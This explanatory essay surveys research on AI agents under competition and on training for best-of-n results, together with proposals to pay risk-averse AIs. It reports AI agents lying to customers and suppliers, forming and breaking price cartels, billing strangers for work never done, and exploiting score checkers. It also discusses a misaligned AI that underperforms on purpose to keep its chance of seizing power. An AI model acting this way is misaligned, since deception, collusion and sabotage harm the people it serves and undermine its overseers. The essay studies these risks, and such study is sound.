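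Christiano thought preserving human values would be a very small disadvantage, even over cosmic timescales, and saw war and insecure property as the main dangers. Critch agreed about the long run, but thought ignoring human values could give a considerable advantage early on, while many AI systems were rapidly gaining power.

An agent can also postpone its other goals. A company that plans to pay its owners in year 50 can reinvest everything until then, and it will keep pace with a company that never pays them. Neither has a competitive advantage during those 50 years, which supports Christiano's view that agents can produce as a means to other ends.

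The two also disagreed about what counts as alignment. In Critch's account, a company's board at first meets regularly with its AI chief executive to correct course. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the AI to manage without them. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to agree. Critch regards the AI as highly but imperfectly aligned, and warns that small imperfections add up. A system that keeps 99.99% of its alignment at each of a million steps ends up with almost none. Christiano replied that a system that keeps its owners happy from day to day while drifting from what they really want is plainly misaligned.

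A third participant, Carl Shulman, argued that governments with honest AI advisers would hear about the danger in time. The United States, its main allies and China account for about 40% of the world economy and a larger share of the AI industry, and they have regulated companies for much less serious reasons. Critch still saw at least a 10% chance of a race this century in which two or more cultures gradually give up control of their technology until humanity dies out.

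The disagreement affects what researchers should work on. Critch wanted more of them to study how companies and countries can bargain their way out of such races. Christiano and Shulman expected more from aligning individual systems, since these scenarios are hard to make plausible without severe alignment failures. Their case is stronger where owners can easily check what their agents are doing. If checking takes so long that a company loses its place in the market, the boards in Critch's scenario have a real reason to stop checking.

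### Can good values compete?

In a 2025 talk titled *Can goodness compete?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith separated two problems that this kind of debate often mixes together. The first is the negative-sum contest, such as an arms race or, on a small scale, the contract game. Everyone ends up worse off than they could have been, so binding agreements can solve the problem, and better technology may make such agreements easier.

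The other problem arises when some values are themselves a disadvantage. Christiano introduced the strategy-stealing assumption, that agents with good values can copy whatever strategies work for others. If so, an agent that wants happiness and one that wants paperclips would gather resources the same way and differ only in how they finally used them. Carlsmith thinks the assumption may well fail. His main example is "locust-like" agents, which want only to grow and to consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster, which an agent with any other use for the galaxy would not do. The locust would also get nothing it wants from an agreement to stop burning galaxies.

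An agent that refuses to lie or steal may lose to one that does both, and an agent that has to protect fragile humans has a weakness that others lack. Less cautious agents may also gain an advantage, even when they make mistakes by their own standards.

The usual remedy is to prevent such agents from arising or becoming powerful. Carlsmith thinks the best futures probably require a good deal of this, but he also finds it frightening, because the necessary control could lead to tyranny or stagnation. One commenter on the talk was less worried, estimating that defenders had about an 80% chance of having the advantage in space and that leaving locusts unchecked would lose around 20% of the future's value.

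A locust, an extreme maximizing agent, benefits from a contest for rank only if its extra speed decides who wins and it keeps winning resources it can use in the next contest. A single prize for the best design gives it no lasting advantage.

### Models that learn to win an audience

Experiments have begun to show what AI agents do under competition. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two messages. Twenty simulated people, played by GPT-4o mini, chose between them, and El and Zou trained the model on the message the majority preferred. In one version, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked the trained models' messages for false or harmful content.

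The table shows the results of that version. A win rate of 50% would mean no improvement over the untrained model.

| Task and model | Win rate after training | False messages before | False messages after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
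| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Falsehoods became more common in five of the six cases, even though El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. People preferred the trained Llama model's sales messages to the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons.

Winning and lying are less closely linked than the paper's abstract suggests. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the sales gain raised misrepresentation by only 5.7%. Qwen's sales messages hardly won more often after training, yet misrepresentation in them rose by 40%.

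The training rewards rank, since a message that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0. But the main experiments have no comparison group in which the audience rates each message separately and the model learns from the ratings. The two competing messages in training are also drafts by the same model. The falsehoods may therefore come from optimizing for an audience that can't check facts, which could happen without competition.

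### Vending machines with rivals next door

In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a longer test, an agent starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It is told that only its final bank balance counts. In a competitive version called Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. They can trade and cooperate, but each receives its own score.

Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (September 2026) reported results for three models in both versions. The averages come from six solo runs per model and four games in which all three competed.

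| Model | Final balance alone | Final balance against rivals | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | −27% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | −25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | −12% |

Rivals reduced every model's earnings, but these models did not respond by colluding. Opus 5.5 considered and rejected collusion about 30 times. Its predecessor, Opus 5, had proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games.

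One cartel formed in a July 2026 contest among Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3. The agents could email one another under pseudonyms (Vending Times, *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition*, 2026). All three paid $1.50 a bottle for drinks, and Sol proposed that none of them sell for less than $2.15. When the others agreed, Sol cut its price to $2.14 (Reece, 2026). Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to a Ukrainian news report (Сизов, *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, 2026).

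A price one cent lower was enough to take all those sales. When customers buy from whoever is cheapest, pay that depends on an agent's own balance can therefore act like a rank payoff. But Arena doesn't isolate the effect of rank. Comparing it with the solo version shows the effect of having rivals, but both versions score agents on an absolute amount of money. An agent in second place therefore has no reason to gamble for first, though a contestant for a single prize would.

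The solo runs also show that agents deceive without competitors. Opus 5.5 paid one supplier $1.35 for a soda, then told another that its current supplier charged $1.00, and the second supplier matched the invented price. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents each received $300, a computer and instructions to make as much money as possible. One billed strangers over $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and another sent unwanted emails to about 780 job seekers. These agents had no prize for beating anyone, so such behavior doesn't require competition for rank.

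An experimenter could isolate the effect of rank by giving two groups of agents the same task and rivals, then telling one group that only each agent's final balance counts and the other that only each agent's final place counts. Showing some agents the standings during the contest would test whether those that fall behind take more risk.

### Winning by doing less

In Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, models devise real businesses and compete to make the most profit. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports the first results. Three models each ran five businesses, starting each with $1,000, and all 15 lost money.

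GPT-6.2 Astra came first, with an average loss of $89 and no sales. It spent only $65 per business on advertising and turned away some paying customers because it interpreted a 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the contest's 12 sales, but spent heavily on advertising and lost $203 per business. Gemini 4 Neon made the other sale and lost $256 per business.

Because the ranking uses profit, this contest doesn't separate rank from absolute reward either. It is also weak evidence of which model is best at business, because it had only five businesses per model and lasted little more than three days. But the level needed to win was very low, since an agent that left its $1,000 in the bank would have beaten all three.

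## What payoffs for the best result ask of AI systems

A company that needs a faster program can have an AI model write thousands of versions and use only the fastest. Writing and testing the others takes computing time, but it doesn't matter whether they are slightly slower or fail to run. As in Weitzman's search problem, each attempt is valuable only for its chance of beating the best so far.

AI developers usually train models to raise their average score rather than their best score. In reinforcement learning, they do this by making a model more likely to repeat outputs that score well. This suits a model that answers each customer once, but it can be wrong for discovery. Suppose one model always writes programs that score 5, while another scores 10 one time in ten and 2 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 5 against 2.8, but the best of 20 programs from the second scores 9.0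 on average.

### From the average to the maximum

The entropic objective is a formula that covers both goals and everything between them. For an uncertain reward R, it is

(1/β) log E[exp(βR)],

where β is a positive number that the developer chooses and the logarithm is natural. The exponential makes high rewards count more than proportionally, and the logarithm converts the result back into units of reward. The table applies the formula to the second model. In training, each output's weight is proportional to exp(βR), and the last column shows how much of the total goes to the tenth of programs that score 10.

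| β | Value of the objective | Weight on programs that score 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 2.80 | 10% |
| 0.1 | 3.16 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 5.70 | 86% |
| 1 | 7.70 | 99.7% |
| 5 | 9.54 | Almost 100% |

The objective approaches the average as β approaches zero and the maximum of 10 as β grows. The steady model's objective is 5 at every β, and the erratic model overtakes it when β is about 0.4. The rarity of the best result matters little when β is high. If only one program in 1,000 scored 10, the objective at β = 5 would still be 8.6.

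### Training a model on a single problem

*Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) uses this objective in TTT-Discover, a method that trains a language model while it works on one problem. In each of 50 rounds, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b writes 512 candidate solutions, and the method then adjusts the model's weights. Most attempts build on an earlier solution. The method rates these starting points partly by the best result they have led to, whereas earlier methods used the average. A run costs about $500 and returns the single best solution.

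No constant β worked well for every task. A large β made training unstable early on, while a small one gave almost no signal later, when the remaining improvements were tiny. TTT-Discover therefore adjusts β for each starting point by limiting how far the weights can shift the mix of outputs.

The method set records on most of the problems that Yuksekgonul and colleagues tried. One was a contest to speed up a calculation used in predicting protein structures. On Nvidia's H100 chip, its best program took 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry. Training made a large difference, since the best of 25,600 programs from the untrained model took 5,390 microseconds.

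Training made less difference in Erdős's minimum overlap problem, which dates from 1955 and concerns a constant that mathematicians can only bound. TTT-Discover lowered the upper bound from the human record of 0.380927 to 0.380876, but 25,600 attempts without training reached 0.380906, about two-fifths of that improvement. TTT-Discover failed to set a record on another mathematical problem, and in a second programming contest its programs were not significantly faster than the best human ones.

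Anyone can check a mathematical bound by calculation, but speed is a less complete measure of a program's quality. The organizers of the first contest pointed out that the winning program stores some numbers at low precision. The rules allowed this, but it could cause errors in real use.

### Keeping rare results within reach

Developers who train a general model can't usually make 25,600 attempts at every question. *What should post-training optimize?* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) therefore uses a few answers to estimate how good the best of many would be, assuming that the upper tail of the scores follows a bell curve. The best of 100 answers then averages about 1.8 of the top tenth's standard deviations above the top tenth's mean, and the best of 1,000 averages about 3.6. A developer who plans to draw more answers should therefore train more for spread among the good ones. In experiments on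 following instructions, this method gave better best-of-n results than training for the average. If the scores have a heavy tail, however, it will underestimate the best of a large number of answers.

Training for the average can also make a model's outputs less varied. Riaz, Umer and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty for Test-Time Discovery*, attribute this to a penalty on variance. The average doesn't penalize variance, since a certain 5 is worth the same as an even chance of 0 or 10. But training gradually eliminates any approach with a slightly lower average, along with its rare excellent results.

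Training for the best result doesn't necessarily preserve variety. Riaz and colleagues ran TTT-Discover with a small model, Qwen3-8B, on four mathematical problems and sorted the correct solutions into families of algorithms. They measured variety in bits, where one bit corresponds to two equally common families. Variety fell to 0.65 bits even though TTT-Discover uses the entropic objective, presumably because training concentrated on whichever family had produced the best scores. Their own method trains five slightly different versions of the model and gives a bonus to solutions on which the versions disagree. It kept variety at about 1.42 bits, and its best solution beat TTT-Discover's on three of the four problems, though with only 64 attempts per round.

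### Searching without training the model

*Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling* (Beck, Ogren and Kobren, 2026) leaves the model unchanged. In each round, the model generates 64 or 512 edits of the best program found so far. If the best edit scores at least as well as that program, the next round starts from the edit.

In under five hours, Hill Sampling set a record among published methods for packing 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. It reached 2.6359830849, up from the previous record of 2.6359830774. The improvement is less than one hundred-millionth, which hardly helps anyone who wants to pack circles, but it matters to someone who pays for holding the record.

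Beck and colleagues also tried evolution strategies, a form of training that makes random changes to a model's weights and then moves the weights toward the changes that scored well. On the circle problem, this raised the average score but lowered the best one. Making random changes without learning from them gave a higher best score than evolution strategies did, repeated sampling from the unchanged model did better still, and Hill Sampling did best. On a problem about sets of whole numbers, all the methods did about equally well. Forcing the model's outputs to stay varied didn't help, so variety isn't enough by itself.

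*HarnessTTT* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trains a second model to direct the search. This second model writes harnesses, meaning the instructions, tools and control rules around the model that does the task. The task model's weights stay fixed. The second model gets a higher reward when its harness leads to a solution that closes more of the gap to a published record. With the same number of attempts, this produced better results sooner than training the task model.

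A nine-billion-parameter model scored 1.17 on circle packing with an open version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, which searches by having a language model repeatedly rewrite programs. HarnessTTT raised the same model's score to 2.64. Ma and colleagues also gave GPT-5.5 harnesses developed with smaller models, and it matched or beat the best reported result on nine of 14 tasks.

The table compares results on Erdős's problem, where a lower bound is better.

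| Method | What changes during the search | Model | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best human result | – | – | 0.380927 |
| AlphaEvolve | Prompts and stored programs | Gemini 2.0 | 0.380924 |
| HarnessTTT | A second model, which writes harnesses | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.380919 |
| 25,600 separate attempts | Nothing | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380906 |
| Hill Sampling | The program to edit | Mistral Small 3.1 (24B) | 0.380898 |
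| Hill Sampling | The program to edit | gpt-oss-20b | 0.380882 |
| TTT-Discover | The model's weights | gpt-oss-120b | 0.380876 |

The table can't rank the methods because the models differ too much. But Hill Sampling came close to TTT-Discover with a model about a sixth the size, and TTT-Discover reached only 0.380932 with Qwen3-8B. Beck and colleagues' results show that a simple search can achieve much of what an employer might want from training. Beck and colleagues tested a different kind of training from TTT-Discover's, so their results don't show that TTT-Discover's training is useless.

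### Where the maximizing happens

In Hill Sampling, a few lines of ordinary code do the maximizing by comparing scores and keeping the higher one, so the model only has to suggest edits. The model's standard instructions include a record to beat, but on the circle problem a version without those instructions reached the same best score. An employer could therefore put an agent with limited ambition inside such a loop and still get record results.

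The whole loop is still a maximizer, however, and the agent's own limits may not restrain it. The effect of selection multiplies over successive rounds, as it does for a quantilizer that picks separately at each step. The circle record took 14 rounds of 512 attempts, which can make a particular sequence of edits up to 512¹⁴, or about 10³⁸, times as likely. A quantilizer's guarantee about harm would mean almost nothing at that scale. The same number of separate attempts would make a particular result at most 7,168 times as likely.

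Limiting a system's scope offers better protection. Each candidate is a program that runs for a limited time and has to return a list of circles, which a checker scores. Even so, Beck and colleagues had to strengthen their checkers after programs exploited them.

If the maximizing happens in training, errors in the measure can do more damage. Suppose one program in 1,000 from the erratic model gets a false score of 20. When β is 1, that program receives over 99% of the training weight. TTT-Discover's limit on β reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. An employer can keep the winning program and delete the trained model, so the agents that later use the program need not be maximizers. If the employer keeps the model for other work, the model may retain habits that helped only on the original problem. Training a model to achieve high scores may or may not make it value them for their own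 sake.

HarnessTTT doesn't change the weights of the model that does the task, but a harness can include a rule that restarts the model when it stops making progress. If that model were a satisficer, training could favor harnesses that keep it working past the point where it would otherwise stop. A limit stated only in the instructions would be easy to overwrite, but a fixed budget of attempts would remain in place if the second model couldn't change it. People can read a harness and look for such rules, which is much harder to do with a model's weights.

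Finally, the model itself could aim for the best possible result and decide how many attempts to make and where to find more computing power. None of these systems needs such an aim, because people set the number of attempts in advance. It might help when the work requires a long plan or when failed attempts are costly. For example, a company can't launch 25,600 businesses and keep the best one, as it can with programs that it tests overnight.

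### Paying an agent that dislikes risk

A risk-averse agent seems badly suited to work that rewards long shots. Setting β = −α in the entropic objective gives the certain amount that a risk-averse agent with the valuation u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw) considers as good as a gamble. With α at 0.5, a gamble that pays $10 one time in ten and $2 otherwise is worth only $2.21 to this agent.

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs*, by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, argues that an agent with this valuation can still be useful, because the employer decides how the agent's pay depends on the employer's results, as hedge funds do for their traders.

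For example, suppose α is 0.01 per dollar. The employer can have a certain profit of $40,000 or an even chance of $100,000 or nothing. The gamble is worth $10,000 more on average. If the agent receives 1% of the profit, it chooses between a certain $400 and an even chance of $1,000 or nothing, and it takes the $400. To make it risk-neutral with the employer's money, the employer can pay

−100 × ln(1 − profit/$200,000) dollars.

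The agent then gets $22 for a profit of $40,000 and $69 for a profit of $100,000. It values these payments at 0.2 and 0.5, exactly in proportion to profit, so it prefers the gamble. The pay rule is just convex enough to cancel the agent's dislike of risk. Forethought proposes a similar formula for paying AIs during training, so that whatever raises their expected reward also raises the expected value they place on their pay.

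The formula has an upper limit because the agent's valuation never reaches 1. The payment grows without bound as profit approaches $200,000, and no payment can keep the agent risk-neutral beyond that. The employer can raise the limit to $20 million, but the agent then earns only 20 cents for a profit of $40,000 and 50 cents for $100,000. Other influences on the agent could easily outweigh this difference. The scheme therefore works best when results have a known ceiling and worst when they have the heavy tail that makes long shots most valuable.

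Paying a risk-averse agent may also stop it from deliberately doing poor work. Forethought considers a misaligned AI that has a 50% chance of seizing power and is asked to do a task that would lower that chance to 49%. A risk-neutral AI would demand almost 2% of the universe to do the task well, but an AI with a risk-aversion parameter α of 0.01 would accept $1.99.

These arguments require the agent to treat its own money differently from its employer's. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, the risk aversion trained into the models partly spread to choices about money for a user. An employer may therefore get an agent that is too cautious with the employer's money, whatever the agent is paid. The training didn't significantly reduce scores on a general knowledge test, but that test doesn't measure willingness to try long shots.

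### Work that nobody can judge yet

Critics object that payment can only elicit work as good as the payer can recognize. This is a serious problem for research on AI safety, where a plan may look sound and still fail. If an AI gets paid when people accept its plan, it has a reason to propose a plan they will like.

Thornley replies by separating two payments. The AI gets a basic payment for following instructions and not being caught doing anything suspicious, whether or not people accept its plan. It gets a bonus later, once people can judge the work properly. The AI then loses no pay by giving honest advice, and it may earn the bonus. A risk-averse AI needs only a small bonus. Forethought calculates that the $394 that secures an AI's cooperation in its main example would rise to only about $633 if the AI had to wait five years and discounted future money by 10% a year. It also suggests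 auditing parts of the work and having another AI criticize it.

The reply works only if honest advice hardly ever puts the basic payment at risk. With α at 0.01, a guaranteed $500 is worth 0.993 to the agent, out of a possible 1. If giving honest but unwelcome advice carried a 1% chance of looking suspicious and losing the $500, no bonus would persuade the agent to give it. A basic payment of $100 is worth only 0.63, so a large enough bonus would persuade the agent to take that risk. But the smaller payment would deter the agent from rebelling only if a rebellion had less than a 63% chance of success. Raising the basic payment therefore deters rebellion more securely but makes the bonus less able to encourage bold work.

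Thornley also points out that developers would still first try to build AI that wants to do good work, with risk aversion as a safeguard if they fail. The difficulty with bonuses matters mainly in that case.

### When copies fail together

A large employer can usually be risk-neutral about each project because gains and losses average out across many projects. Suppose each project earns $10,000 on average with a standard deviation of $50,000, and profits follow a bell curve. A single project loses money 42% of the time, but 100 independent projects together lose money only 2% of the time.

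If copies of one AI model run all the projects, they may share the same blind spots and make the same mistakes at the same time. If the profits of any two projects have a correlation of 0.3, a portfolio of 100 projects loses money 36% of the time, and so does a portfolio of 10,000. Adding copies increases the expected total profit but barely reduces the risk of an overall loss. An employer who rewards every copy for being risk-neutral could therefore end up taking one very large gamble.

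Risk-averse copies of an AI system might also reason that if they all gamble, their gains and losses will average out. Forethought notes that this argument applies only if the gambles are independent. Even then, the agent it recommends would not be persuaded, because it values outcomes in such a way that if it rejects each of several independent gambles, it also rejects all of them taken together.

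Similar copies are less useful for discovery too. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of 100 independent attempts averages 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If every pair of attempts has a correlation of 0.5, the best averages only 1.8, about the same as the best of 16 independent attempts. An employer can mix models from several developers, but this helps only if the models make different mistakes.
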